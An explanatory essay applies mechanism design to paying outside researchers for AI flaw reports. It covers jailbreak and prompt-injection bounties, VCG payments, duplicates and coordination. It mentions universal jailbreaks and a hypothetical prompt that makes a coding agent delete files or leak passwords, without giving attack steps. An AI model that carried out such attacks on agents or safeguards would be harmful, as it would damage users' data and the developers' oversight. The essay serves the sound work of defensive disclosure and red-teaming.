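# Paying outside researchers to find and report flaws in AI systems: which payment rules lead to efficient search

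## What is being bought, and what efficient search means

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who find security weaknesses in a product and report them to its maker. AI developers, the organisations that build or run AI systems, adopted the practice from the software industry. They use it for ordinary security bugs in their websites and apps, and some now use it for failures of the models themselves. Independent researchers take up these offers, alone or in teams. They choose their own hours and targets, and earn nothing if they find nothing. Most of the economics of bug bounties comes from the fact that developers want researchers to search but can pay them only for what they find.

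### From search to payment

HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes, describes the process in an account reproduced in a 2023 study of AI safety bounties by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The developer first sets a budget and a scope, which lists the systems outsiders may test and how they may test them. A researcher who finds a possible flaw writes a report that describes it, its effect, its severity and the steps that reproduce it. The developer's staff repeat those steps and pay if the flaw is real.

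Most companies leave part of this work to a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the company chooses the scope and the payment amounts, while the platform takes in reports, handles triage (checking whether a report is valid, new and serious), settles disputes and processes payment. The platform also sets the conditions under which a researcher may submit reports.

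The usual reward is a posted bounty, an amount that the developer announces in advance for a valid report of a given kind. It is generally a winner-takes-all prize, so the first valid report earns the money and a duplicate, a later valid report of the same flaw, earns nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised its reward to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions, here about biological weapons and similar risks. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's broader safety programme pays up to $7,500, and the company decides whether to pay and how much. Because the posted figure is a maximum, a researcher has to guess the likely payment before deciding whether to start.

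Whoever pays for a report often also grades it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers judge the severity of jailbreaks by criteria that differ between companies and are often kept private.

A developer can instead hire testers, as OpenAI did when it paid invited experts a salary to examine GPT-4 before release. The developer then bears the risk that a search finds nothing. Under a bounty the researcher bears that risk, and will want a reward that covers the failed searches as well as the successful one.

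### What counts as a flaw in an AI system

Conventional security has a fairly settled idea of what researchers look for. MITRE, which manages the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A hiring model that marks down one group of applicants does not obviously qualify. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, therefore propose the wider term "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They keep "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

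For payment purposes, a flaw is a reproducible way to make an AI system fail or cause harm. This includes conventional security bugs and failures of model behaviour. The flaw must be reproducible because the developer has to check a claim before paying for it.

The range is wide. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of AI companies and sorted the weaknesses they mention by where they sit:

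- in the surrounding system, as when one customer can read another's data;
- in the model, as with prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that hijacks a model when it reads it, or with model extraction, where someone copies a model by querying it;
- in the product's features, as when a chatbot produces harmful content or invents facts.

Companies accept reports of the data breach far more readily than reports of the invented fact.

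Part of the reason is that model behaviour is probabilistic. Cattell and colleagues observe that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that everyone expects them to make mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report that it missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only lead the developer to update the training data. A report of an easy way to get past the filter is useful. There are also some errors that a developer cannot accept even once.

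A bounty programme has to set a threshold somewhere in that range. In March, OpenAI (2026) set a minimum of 50% reproducibility for attacks that hijack a user's AI agent through text planted by a third party. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary. An attack that works 40% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who made three independent attempts would succeed at least once in 78% of cases.

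It is also hard to say where intended behaviour ends. Suppose an independent auditor certifies a model as unbiased, and a researcher later reports bias against a group the auditor never examined. The report may be right or may rest on a skewed sample, and Cattell and colleagues doubt that outsiders can always tell which. A developer can also reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot verify. Piao and colleagues found that reasons for exclusion included that the model was behaving as expected, the report showed no measurable impact, the behaviour was not consistently reproducible, and no patch was possible.

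A payment rule needs to define what counts as one flaw, because that determines which reports are duplicates. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. If a single change to the safeguards closes fifty of those jailbreaks, the developer could count them as fifty flaws or as one.

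Flaws in AI systems are also harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A fix may require retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often solve only part of the problem and cost a lot of money or significantly reduce performance. OpenAI deals with this by limiting which issues it pays for. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, an eligible issue must have a clear set of steps that would address it, and the company does not reward requests for general product improvements. Researchers who can reach a model only through a closed interface often cannot see which version they are testing. Once the developer has changed the model, they can no longer reproduce the problem, so they lose the evidence they would need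 to dispute an unpaid report.

Finally, several developers' models may share the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues call these "universal flaws", while OpenAI uses "universal" to describe the range of questions that a jailbreak unlocks. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher who wants every affected company to know has to write to each one. *Position* (2024), a paper on reporting AI security flaws, lists the ownership of a vulnerability among the unresolved problems. As a result, a report can be worth much less to the developer who receives it than to society as a whole.

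### Search that the payer cannot see

Searching takes time and skill, and often computing power. Its cost depends on the researcher's ability and on what else they could be doing, and only the researcher knows it. In the model in *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023), each member of a crowd has a private cost of searching and decides whether to search. Each person who searches finds the object with some fixed probability, independently of the others. The choice is yes or no because searches tend to have large fixed costs and people who start one often put in as much effort as they can. In Oyama and colleagues' model, effort varies continuously, the cost rises with the square of effort, and a valid report brings reputation as well as money. The yes-or-no model is enough to show the problem.

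A researcher who reports nothing may have worked for three months or not at all. If the developer paid for effort, researchers who had done no work would also claim to have worked. The search is covert, meaning that the developer can't observe how much a researcher searches or what the search costs, so it can pay only for results.

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce it, has a literature on this difficulty. Much of it, including *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025), concerns auctions in which a bidder may pay to find out what an object is worth to them before bidding, without the seller seeing them do so. In *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) ask more generally whether a mechanism can give people the right incentives to acquire information and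 then make the best use of what they have learned. With AI flaws, researchers acquire information by searching, which the developer does not see, and the developer then decides what to do about the flaws they find.

The question involves two standards of efficiency. Ex ante efficiency means that people do the right amount of searching, judged before anyone knows what they will find. Ex post efficiency means that people make the best use of whatever they have found. Here, that means the researcher reports the flaw and the developer repairs it if the repair is worth its cost.

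Whether one rule can meet both standards depends on whether participants have private values, meaning that each participant's payoff from an outcome depends only on their own information. A developer that already knows what closing a certain hole is worth to it satisfies this condition, whatever the researcher knows. If only the researcher, having seen the flaw, can tell whether a repair is worth $10,000 or $1 million to the developer, values are interdependent, because one participant's information changes what the outcome is worth to another. Bergemann and Välimäki proved that under private values the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which equals what a participant's presence adds to the welfare of everyone else, meets both standards. They also proved that the two standards conflict in general under common values, where one person's information affects everyone's payoff.

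### One flaw and two researchers

In a simple example of these standards, everyone knows that a model has a certain flaw, but nobody knows how to trigger it. Fixing the flaw is worth a total of $100,000 to everyone affected, after subtracting the cost of the repair. Two researchers could each search for a way to trigger it at a cost of $30,000, and each would succeed with probability 0.5, independently of the other. They decide simultaneously whether to search, before either can learn the other's result.

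| Researchers who search | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Expected value of the fix | Cost of search | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One | 50% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Two | 75% | $75,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |

The 75% comes from the formula in *Crowdsearch*. If each of n searchers succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which here is 1 − 0.5². Adding a second researcher raises the chance of a find by only 25 percentage points, because half of the second researcher's successes duplicate a find by the first. That increase is worth $25,000 but the second search costs $30,000, so it is efficient to have exactly one searcher.

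The table leaves out the bounty because a payment only moves money from one party to the other, and it affects efficiency only by changing what people do. Suppose that one researcher searches and the developer pays $70,000 for a find. The researcher expects to receive $35,000 and spends $30,000, a gain of $5,000. If the developer gets the whole benefit of the fix, it expects $50,000 less the $35,000 it will pay on average, a gain of $15,000. Together they gain $20,000, as before. But a developer looking after its own interests, like the organiser in Gersbach and colleagues' model, counts the prize as a cost and ignores what the searchers spend, since they bear it themselves.

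Sending only one researcher is efficient ex ante even though that researcher finds nothing half the time, because ex ante efficiency depends on the odds before the search. An outcome can meet one standard and fail the other. If both researchers search and the developer promptly fixes whatever they find, the result is efficient ex post but falls $5,000 short ex ante. If one researcher searches, finds the flaw and reports it, but the developer never acts on the report, the search was efficient ex ante but the result is inefficient ex post. The example has private values by construction, because nothing a researcher learns can change the $100,000.

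The answer depends on both researchers choosing at the same time. If one could wait and search only after the other had failed, the expected net gain would rise to $30,000: $20,000 from the first search, plus a 50% chance of needing a second search, also worth $20,000. But taking turns is hard to organise because search is covert, so the payer cannot tell a failed search from one that never happened.

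The reasoning carries over to any number of researchers. A researcher should search if the expected value that their search adds, given what others will find anyway, exceeds its cost. For a single flaw worth W, with k other people already searching, the condition is

W × q × (1 − q)ᵏ > c,

where c is the researcher's own cost. With the numbers above, the left-hand side is $50,000 when nobody else is searching, $25,000 when one other person is, and $12,500 when two are. Both researchers should search if each can do it for less than $25,000, and neither should if each would have to spend more than $50,000.

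"Others" includes the developer's own staff. If an internal team had an even chance of finding the flaw, a lone outsider's contribution would fall to $25,000, and an outside search costing $30,000 would no longer be worthwhile. Attackers are not included, because their finds don't substitute for a researcher's report. In the model that Oyama and colleagues extend, attackers race researchers to the same severe bugs, and when an attacker finds one first, the developer learns of it only through the damage.

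The condition tests one researcher at a time, so it can leave open which one should search. Suppose searching would cost one researcher $30,000 and the other $40,000. Either meets the condition when searching alone, and once one searches, the other should not. The net gain is $20,000 if the cheaper researcher searches and $10,000 if the other does. A payer who knew the costs would choose the cheaper researcher.

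### What the designer of a payment rule has to settle

Without that knowledge, the designer has to rely on researchers' own decisions, and faces these questions:

1. What payment makes a researcher's private gain from searching match what the search adds for everyone?
2. Do private values hold for AI flaws, or does a report change what the developer believes a fix to be worth?
3. Who should fund the payments when users and rival developers share the benefit, and will the money suffice?
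4. If the ideal payment is impractical, how large should a posted bounty or prize be, and how many finders should receive it?
5. What leads a researcher who has found a flaw to report it, when they could sell it, publish it or keep it?
6. How should the rule change when AI tools make searching cheap and submitting a report cheaper still?
7. What have existing programmes paid, and what have they received in return?

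## Paying each researcher what their report adds

A researcher decides whether to search by weighing the expected payment against the cost. This decision is efficient if the expected payment equals the expected benefit of the search to everyone else. The VCG payment has this property. It is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published the ideas behind it in 1961, 1971 and 1973. The payment is easiest to understand in an auction.

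### The payment in an ordinary auction

Suppose three people value an object at $90, $70 and $40. Under the VCG rule, they submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the object and pays the highest losing bid. If everyone bids honestly, the $90 bidder wins and pays $70. That is the value the others lose by the winner taking part, since the $70 bidder would otherwise have had the object. The losers pay nothing, because their taking part doesn't change who gets the object.

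Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) set out the general formula in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*. Let vᵢ(x) be the value of outcome x to participant i, and V₋ᵢ(x) its total value to everyone else. The mechanism picks the outcome x* with the highest total value according to the bids, and charges participant i

max V₋ᵢ(x) − V₋ᵢ(x*),

which is the best the others could have done without i, minus what they get with i there. Subtracting that charge from i's own value gives i's payoff:

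[vᵢ(x*) + V₋ᵢ(x*)] − max V₋ᵢ(x).

The bracket is total welfare. The amount subtracted from it is what the others could have had in i's absence, which i's bid cannot change. So i does best when total welfare is as high as possible, and an honest bid lets the mechanism find that outcome. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) describes the rule as identifying a truthful participant's utility with total welfare.

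Bidders can't gain by lying about what the object is worth to them. If the $90 bidder offers $60, they lose the auction and miss the $20 gain. If the $40 bidder offers $100, they win, pay $90 and lose $50. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a best choice whatever the others do.

### From bids to flaw reports

With flaws, let R stand for everything that researchers report, and R₋ᵢ for everything that people other than researcher i report. Let W(R) be the value, to everyone affected, of the best set of repairs the developer could make knowing R, after subtracting the cost of those repairs. Researcher i then receives

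W(R) − W(R₋ᵢ).

A researcher gets paid because their report allows a repair that the other reports would not have allowed, whereas a winning bidder in an auction pays because their win keeps another bidder from getting the object.

Suppose one researcher, Ana, reports a flaw worth $100,000 to fix and another worth $20,000, while a second researcher, Ben, reports only the $100,000 flaw. Together the reports are worth $120,000. Ben's report alone would be worth $100,000, so Ana receives the $20,000 that hers adds. Ben receives nothing because Ana's report alone would be worth the full $120,000.

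Because W measures repairs, the developer does not have to decide how many flaws a report contains. If one change to the safeguards closes fifty jailbreaks and is worth $100,000, a researcher who is the only one to report any of them receives $100,000 whether they report one or all fifty. If Ana reports half of the jailbreaks and Ben reports the other half, and either half alone would have led the developer to make the change, neither receives anything.

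The rule also gives researchers a reason to disclose everything they find, as long as the developer can verify reports and reporting takes no effort or money. Researchers can't profit from inventing flaws that the developer will check, so they can mislead the developer only by withholding real ones. If Ana discloses a set of flaws D, she receives W(R₋ᵢ ∪ D) − W(R₋ᵢ), where R₋ᵢ is what the others report. Adding a flaw to D cannot lower her payment, because the developer can always ignore it and W(R₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on what she discloses. Ana therefore cannot earn more by withholding a flaw, whatever the others report.

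Reporting a flaw need not be Ana's only best choice. She gains nothing by reporting one that Ben has also reported, so if writing it up took a day, she might not bother when she felt sure he had reported it.

The argument also relies on the developer choosing the best repairs. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* warns that VCG payments can stop rewarding honesty when the procedure for choosing an outcome doesn't find the best one. Suppose a team can make only one repair this month and always takes the newest report first. Ana has reported a flaw worth $100,000 and then finds one worth $5,000. If she reports the second flaw, the team repairs it instead of the first, and a payment based on the actual repairs falls by $95,000, so she is better off not reporting it.

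This rule has another problem when flaws work only in combination. Suppose an attack needs two flaws, and fixing either is worth nothing unless a researcher has shown how they combine. If Ana reports both, she receives $100,000. If she opens two accounts and reports one flaw from each, both reports are essential to the repair, so each account earns $100,000 and she receives $200,000 in total. The developer has to know who is behind each account for the rule to work.

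### The theorem on covert information acquisition

The analysis so far assumes that researchers already have their findings. Bergemann and Välimäki's theorem covers how much participants decide to spend on learning before they take part in the mechanism.

A small auction shows why VCG payments lead bidders to learn the efficient amount. A firm is bidding for a licence that is equally likely to be worth $100,000 or $20,000 to it, and it could find out which by surveying its customers. Its only rival values the licence at $60,000. Without the survey, the firm bids its average value of $60,000 and ties with the rival. The licence then yields $60,000 on average whoever gets it, and the firm gains nothing after paying. With the survey, the firm wins and pays $60,000 if its value is $100,000, and lets the rival have the licence if its value is $20,000.

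The survey therefore gives the firm an even chance of gaining $40,000, an expected gain of $20,000. It also raises the expected total value by $20,000, from $60,000 to $80,000 (the average of $100,000 and $60,000). Because the firm's expected gain equals society's, the firm commissions the survey exactly when it costs less than it is worth to society.

The proof follows from the payoff formula for auctions, which *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* works out for a single object. With VCG payments, a bidder's payoff before subtracting learning costs is the value of the object to whoever gets it, minus the highest value among that bidder's rivals. Learning can change who gets the object, and therefore the total value, but not what the object is worth to the rivals. The bidder also bears the full cost of their own learning, which is the only cost their decision affects. So when a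 bidder learns a little more or less, their payoff and total welfare change by the same amount.

The proof assumes private values, so a firm's survey reveals only what the licence is worth to that firm. If the survey also revealed what the licence was worth to a rival, the amount the formula subtracts would depend on what the firm had learned, and the proof would fail.

### Carrying the proof over to search

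This result has to be adapted to apply to flaws, because participants in the theorem learn what an outcome is worth to them. A researcher looking for flaws usually has no stake in which repairs the developer makes, apart from the payment. Searching increases what the researcher can offer the developer.

*Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) credits Rogerson (1992) with showing that VCG mechanisms also give participants the right incentives for earlier investments that change their valuations or costs. Rogerson studied the "hold-up" problem, in which someone invests too little because they expect the other side to keep most of the gains once the investment is made. Researchers face the same danger, since a developer could offer very little for a report after the work is done. Search is also an investment that changes costs, because a researcher cannot deliver a working report until a search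 succeeds and can then deliver it at almost no further cost.

*Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) raises an objection to using VCG in a related problem, where people work to discover information and then report it. A standard VCG mechanism has to calculate each participant's utility, which it can't do unless participants reveal how much effort they made. The flaw payment avoids this difficulty because it depends only on the reports and the value of the repairs. Neither W(R) nor W(R₋ᵢ) includes the effort of searching, which researchers take into account themselves when they decide whether to search.

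The proof for search is short. Let cᵢ be what researcher i spends on searching, and let E[ ] stand for the average over everything that might turn up. The expected net gain to society is

G = E[W(R)] − (the search costs of all researchers).

Researcher i's expected payoff is

E[W(R)] − E[W(R₋ᵢ)] − cᵢ.

Adding and subtracting the search costs of the other researchers turns this into

G − G₋ᵢ,

where G₋ᵢ is the expected value of the others' reports minus the others' search costs. Researcher i cannot affect G₋ᵢ. Any change in how much they search therefore changes their own payoff by exactly as much as it changes the net gain to society.

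The proof requires that one researcher's search does not change what the others find. This condition would fail if Ana published a new attack tool halfway through and Ben used it, because her work would raise the value of his reports and she would receive no credit. The proof still holds if Ana and Ben tend to succeed or fail on the same flaws because some are easier to find. The payer also has to know W once the reports are in, which is a demanding condition for AI flaws.

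### Why duplicates earn nothing

In the running example, with one flaw worth $100,000, the payments if Ana and Ben both search are:

| Who finds the flaw | Probability | Ana receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana | 25% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Only Ben | 25% | $0 | $100,000 |
| Both | 25% | $0 | $0 |
| Neither | 25% | $0 | $0 |

If Ana searches alone, she expects to receive $50,000. After costs, this leaves her $20,000, which is the whole net gain to society. If Ana searches too, Ben will be paid only if he finds the flaw and she doesn't. If he expects her to search, his expected payment is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $25,000, which is less than his $30,000 cost, so he stays out. If he joined, he would lose $5,000 on average, and society's net gain would fall by the same amount.

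The result also holds with more researchers. If k other people are searching for the same flaw, a researcher expects to receive W × q × (1 − q)ᵏ, so they will search exactly when the efficiency condition from the previous section holds.

When both researchers find the flaw, the developer makes a repair worth $100,000 and pays nobody, because it would have made the same repair if either one had not searched. Ben's search adds something only when Ana fails, so he should expect to be paid only then. This may seem unfair, but paying him for duplicating her find would give him a reason to search that has no matching benefit to society.

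Other rules for paying duplicate reports can lead too many researchers to search. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) describes two well-studied rules for rewarding people whose work overlaps. One is marginal contribution, which has the same form as the flaw payment, and the other is equal shares. With equal shares, Ana and Ben would get $50,000 each if both found the flaw. Ben would then expect 0.25 × $100,000 + 0.25 × $50,000 = $37,500 from searching, so he would search too, and the net gain would drop to $15,000. Paying $100,000 to whoever reports first has the same effect if each is equally likely to be first.

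A small payment for duplicates would do no harm in this example. Ben won't search if a duplicate earns him less than $20,000, because at $20,000 his expected earnings would only equal his $30,000 cost (0.25 × $100,000 + 0.25 × $20,000). But if searching cost him $26,000, any duplicate payment above $4,000 would lead him to search. The payer doesn't know researchers' costs, and any positive payment for duplicates will attract some whose costs are slightly too high for their search to be worthwhile.

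The VCG family does allow one kind of consolation payment. Groves showed that the mechanism can add any amount that depends only on what other people report. The developer could give Ben $10,000 whenever Ana reports the flaw without changing his decision, because he would get the money whether or not he had found the flaw, or even searched for it. In an open programme, the developer would owe this money to everyone who might have searched, so the idea is of little use.

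Zero pay for duplicates also gives researchers a reason to collude. If Ana and Ben learn that they both found the flaw, one can keep quiet while the other collects $100,000 and shares it. Disclosing everything is still a best choice for each of them alone, but together they earn more by hiding one report. If they expect to make this deal, each expects $37,500 from searching, the same as under equal shares, so both will search. The developer also has a reason to lie, because it can save $100,000 by claiming that its staff had already found the flaw.

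A further difficulty is timing. To pay Ana correctly, the developer has to know what Ben would have reported without her. This is simple if both send their reports before either can learn the other's result. In a programme that accepts reports all year, Ana may report a flaw in March and the developer may fix it in April. If Ben hasn't found the flaw by then, the developer never learns whether he would have. One solution is to collect sealed reports over a fixed period and open them together, but this leaves the flaw unrepaired in the meantime.

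### More than one equilibrium

Under VCG payments, efficient search is a Nash equilibrium: a combination of choices that nobody can improve on for themselves by changing only their own choice. There may be other equilibria as well, some of them worse. In the example, the expected payoffs after search costs are:

| | Ben searches | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana searches | Ana −$5,000, Ben −$5,000 (society $15,000) | Ana $20,000, Ben $0 (society $20,000) |
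| Ana stays out | Ana $0, Ben $20,000 (society $20,000) | Ana $0, Ben $0 (society $0) |

Ana searching while Ben stays out is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Both are efficient, but each researcher would prefer to be the one who searches. If they have never met and nobody tells them who should search, they have no obvious way to settle on one equilibrium.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each of them decides at random. Suppose Ben searches with probability p. Ana then finds the flaw alone with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.5p), so she expects to receive $50,000 − $25,000p. This equals her $30,000 cost when p is 0.8. If both researchers search with probability 0.8, neither can do better by changing their behaviour. Both search 64% of the time, exactly one searches 32% of the time, and nobody searches 4% of the time. The expected net gain is

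0.64 × $15,000 + 0.32 × $20,000 + 0.04 × $0 = $16,000.

Poor coordination has cost $4,000. The payment did not cause this loss, because $16,000 is the most that two identical researchers can achieve if they choose independently and behave in the same way. If each researcher searches with probability p, the net gain is $40,000p − $25,000p², which is highest at p = 0.8.

*Timely Information from Prediction Markets* notes a related limit. In its setting, each person's best level of effort depends on what others do, so no level of effort is a dominant strategy. Likewise, whether Ana should search depends on what she expects Ben to do, though she should disclose whatever she has found regardless of what he does.

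This is an example of what game theorists call an exact potential game, in which a single quantity changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes their choice. *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* proves that bidders who choose how much to learn before a VCG auction are playing such a game, and that the quantity is expected welfare. In the table, the quantity is the net gain to society. If both are searching and Ben drops out, his payoff and the net gain both rise by $5,000. If nobody is searching and Ana starts, her payoff and the net gain both rise by $20,000.

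Any pattern of search that maximises welfare is therefore an equilibrium, because a change that benefited one researcher would also raise welfare. But an equilibrium may not maximise welfare, because it rules out only improvements that one researcher can make alone. In the earlier case of unequal costs, Ana's search costs $30,000 and Ben's costs $40,000. If Ben is already searching, Ana stays out, although the net gain would be $10,000 higher if she searched instead of him. Both would have to change their decisions at the same time to achieve that gain.

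The paper also argues, by averaging over the bidders, that some welfare-maximising pattern has all of them following the same plan. That argument does not work in this example, because averaging the two efficient equilibria has each researcher searching half the time, which yields only $13,750.

The losses can be larger when researchers choose where to search as well as whether to search. Suppose Ana can test either a model's safeguards on chemistry questions, where a flaw is worth $100,000, or its coding agent, where a flaw is worth $99,000. Ben only knows chemistry. Assume that searching is free and always succeeds. The best arrangement is for Ana to test the coding agent and Ben the chemistry safeguards, for a total of $199,000. But if Ana tests the chemistry safeguards, she earns $100,000 and has no reason to switch. Ben would earn nothing by duplicating her work, so he may as well not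 search, and nobody tests the coding agent.

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, studied games of this type, in which a target's value counts only once however many people choose it. The reward for choosing a target depends on its value and on how many others chose it. They proved that if a reward rule always makes the best arrangement an equilibrium, it cannot guarantee more than half of the best possible value in its worst equilibrium. A different rule can raise that guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but under that rule the best arrangement may not be an equilibrium, and even the best equilibrium is guaranteed to achieve only 63%.

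Their model has no search costs, failed searches or random choices, so these percentages are not forecasts for a bounty programme. They do show that adjusting the reward for duplicates can't fully solve the coordination problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that giving participants more information can overcome this limit. If participants also learn, roughly speaking, the value of the most valuable target nobody has chosen, there is a rule that guarantees 63% in the worst equilibrium and still makes the best arrangement an equilibrium.

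### Using registration to choose the searchers

A developer could supply such information by having researchers register before they search, then recommending what each should search for. A programme that already takes applications, as OpenAI's jailbreak bounty does, could do this during the application process.

In the basic example, the developer could toss a coin and announce that Ana should search and Ben should not. If Ana believes that Ben will stay out, she expects to gain $20,000 by searching. If Ben believes that Ana will search, he expects to lose $5,000 by joining her. Both do best by following the recommendation, so the developer does not have to check whether they do. The expected net gain rises from $16,000 to $20,000 with no change in the payments for flaws.

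When costs differ, the developer has to find out who has the lowest search costs, and it can't rely on researchers' own claims. Suppose again that searching costs Ana $30,000 and Ben $40,000. Whoever gets the recommendation expects to be paid $50,000, so Ben would gain $10,000 from it and has a reason to claim that his costs are lower than Ana's.

The developer can deal with this by charging for the recommendation according to the VCG principle. This is in effect a second-price auction for the right to search. Ana pays the net gain that Ben would have produced in her absence, $50,000 − $40,000 = $10,000, and still expects to come out $10,000 ahead. If Ben understated his costs to take her place, he would have to pay the $20,000 that Ana would have produced, for a search that brings him only $10,000, so he does better to tell the truth.

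*Efficient and optimal mechanisms with private information acquisition costs* (Lu and Ye, 2013) analyses this two-stage arrangement for auctions in which only the bidders know what it would cost them to learn their values. The mechanism first allocates the right to enter and then sells the object. To be efficient, it must sell the object to whoever values it most and set the number of places according to the costs that bidders report, instead of fixing it in advance. In a draft of June 2010, Lu and Ye add that the efficient first stage admits the bidders with the lowest costs. They show that the mechanism can make honest reporting of costs a dominant strategy. An all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid whether or not they get a place, can also produce efficient entry, but auctions that charge the successful bidders a uniform price or their own bids cannot.

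The design in *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* also begins with registration. Bidders report their cost of learning, register a plan for what they will learn and pay a fee. The plan leaves them free to choose how to learn, because the VCG auction that follows already gives them the right incentive. The fee cannot depend on the cost a bidder reports, since everyone would then report whichever cost carried the lowest fee. Ana's $10,000 fee meets the same requirement because it depends on Ben's reported cost. Her own reported cost affects only whether she gets the place.

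Auction designers can reasonably expect companies to pay an entry fee, but independent researchers are less likely to accept one. Ana would pay $10,000 in advance and spend $30,000 on searching, with an even chance of getting nothing back. The developer could instead drop the fee and lower Ana's reward for a find from $100,000 to $80,000, which would cost Ana the same on average. But she would then receive less than her report adds. In this example she would still search, but a researcher who could choose how hard to work would do too little. Without a fee, Ben could also claim the place and then not search. If researchers' costs are similar, the developer may do better to choose among them at random and charge nothing.

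Registration also lets the developer invite researchers in turn. It could invite Ana to search by a deadline, and invite Ben only if she reports nothing. This raises the expected net gain to $30,000, as calculated earlier. If Ana finds the flaw, the developer pays her what her report adds, which is $80,000 rather than $100,000 because Ben would otherwise have searched, for an expected net gain of $20,000. The developer still can't see whether Ana searches, but she expects to receive $40,000 for a search that costs her $30,000, so she searches. Ben has no reason to start early, since waiting spares him the cost of a search whenever Ana succeeds. The disadvantage is that if Ana fails, the flaw stays open for her whole turn before anyone else starts looking.

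## Checking whether private values hold for AI flaws

To compute the flaw payment W(R) − W(R₋ᵢ), the developer must know what its repairs are worth once the reports are in, which is possible only if the reports contain everything relevant. A designer can check whether a researcher knows anything, beyond what the report reveals, that changes what the outcome is worth to someone else. If not, the developer can treat values as private, and the efficiency result from the previous section applies.

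One way to apply the test is to imagine two researchers who submit identical reports but know different things. If the same repair would be worth $100,000 to the developer in one case and $10,000 in the other, values are interdependent. Private values can still hold when a repair's worth is uncertain. If nobody, including the researcher, can tell whether attackers will use a flaw, the developer can base the payment on an average, and the researcher has no private knowledge to exploit.

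### Severity, other models and combinations

Researchers may know more about a flaw's severity than they report. Suppose Ana finds a prompt that makes a coding agent delete files, and knows that a small change would make it leak passwords. She has no reason to hide the worse version, because reporting it raises her payment, but she does have a reason to hide facts that make a flaw less serious. If the attack works only with a setting that almost nobody uses, a repair that looks worth $100,000 may be worth only $10,000, and Ana gains $90,000 by not mentioning the setting. Researchers who expect to get away with this will look for flaws that seem serious, even if they aren't.

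The developer can solve this problem by checking such facts itself. A report can state the model version, the settings and the number of attempts, and the developer's staff can repeat the attack with the settings that most customers use. For example, OpenAI's staff can measure whether an attack on an agent meets the company's 50% success threshold. Severity fails the test only if something important stays hidden after these checks.

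For techniques that also work on other models, whether private values hold depends on which outcomes the payment covers. Suppose Ana reports a jailbreak to one developer and knows that it also works on a rival's model. The repair is worth the same to the first developer's users either way, so private values hold if the payment counts only those users. But the developer may also have to decide whether to publish an account of what it fixed. Publication does little harm if the jailbreak works on only one model, but a lot if it still works on five others. A fund shared by several developers would have the same problem in deciding whom to warn. It could give Ana a reason to mention the other models by paying more for each additional one on which she demonstrates the attack.

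Combinations of flaws threaten private values less than they seem to. If fixing two flaws together is worth $100,000 and fixing either alone is worth nothing, W is still a definite number for every set of reports, provided the developer can see that the flaws combine. But combinations make it harder for researchers to coordinate. Suppose Ana and Ben can each search for one of the two flaws at a cost of $10,000, with an even chance of success. If both search, they find the pair 25% of the time, so the expected value is $25,000 and the net gain is $5,000 after $20,000 in search costs. Each of them is essential to the repair, so each receives $100,000 when both succeed and expects to gain $15,000 after costs. But if Ben doesn't search, Ana would lose $10,000 by searching, so there is also an equilibrium in which neither searches.

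The developer can also create a problem by using one researcher's information to value another's report. Suppose Ben reports a hole that would cost $30,000 to close and seems likely to cause $20,000 of harm, so the developer leaves it open. Ana then shows that attackers could combine it with an ordinary product feature and cause $130,000 of harm. Because of her information, the repair is now worth making, with a value of $100,000 after its cost. If the triage team decides that Ben had already reported a $100,000 flaw, Ana gets nothing, and the next researcher in her position will keep quiet. To avoid this, the developer has to calculate W(R₋ᵢ) from what it would have believed without Ana's report.

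### Why interdependent values distort search

The theory of interdependent values mainly concerns participants with a stake in the outcome, such as bidders. Most independent researchers have no such stake, but companies that build products on a model do, and they may also test it for flaws. Two of these companies might compete for the developer's only free repair team, and what one learns about its exposure could help the other judge its own.

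The licence auction from the previous section helps explain why Bergemann and Välimäki found that ex ante and ex post efficiency conflict in general under common values. With private values, the survey in that auction was worth $20,000 to both the firm and society.

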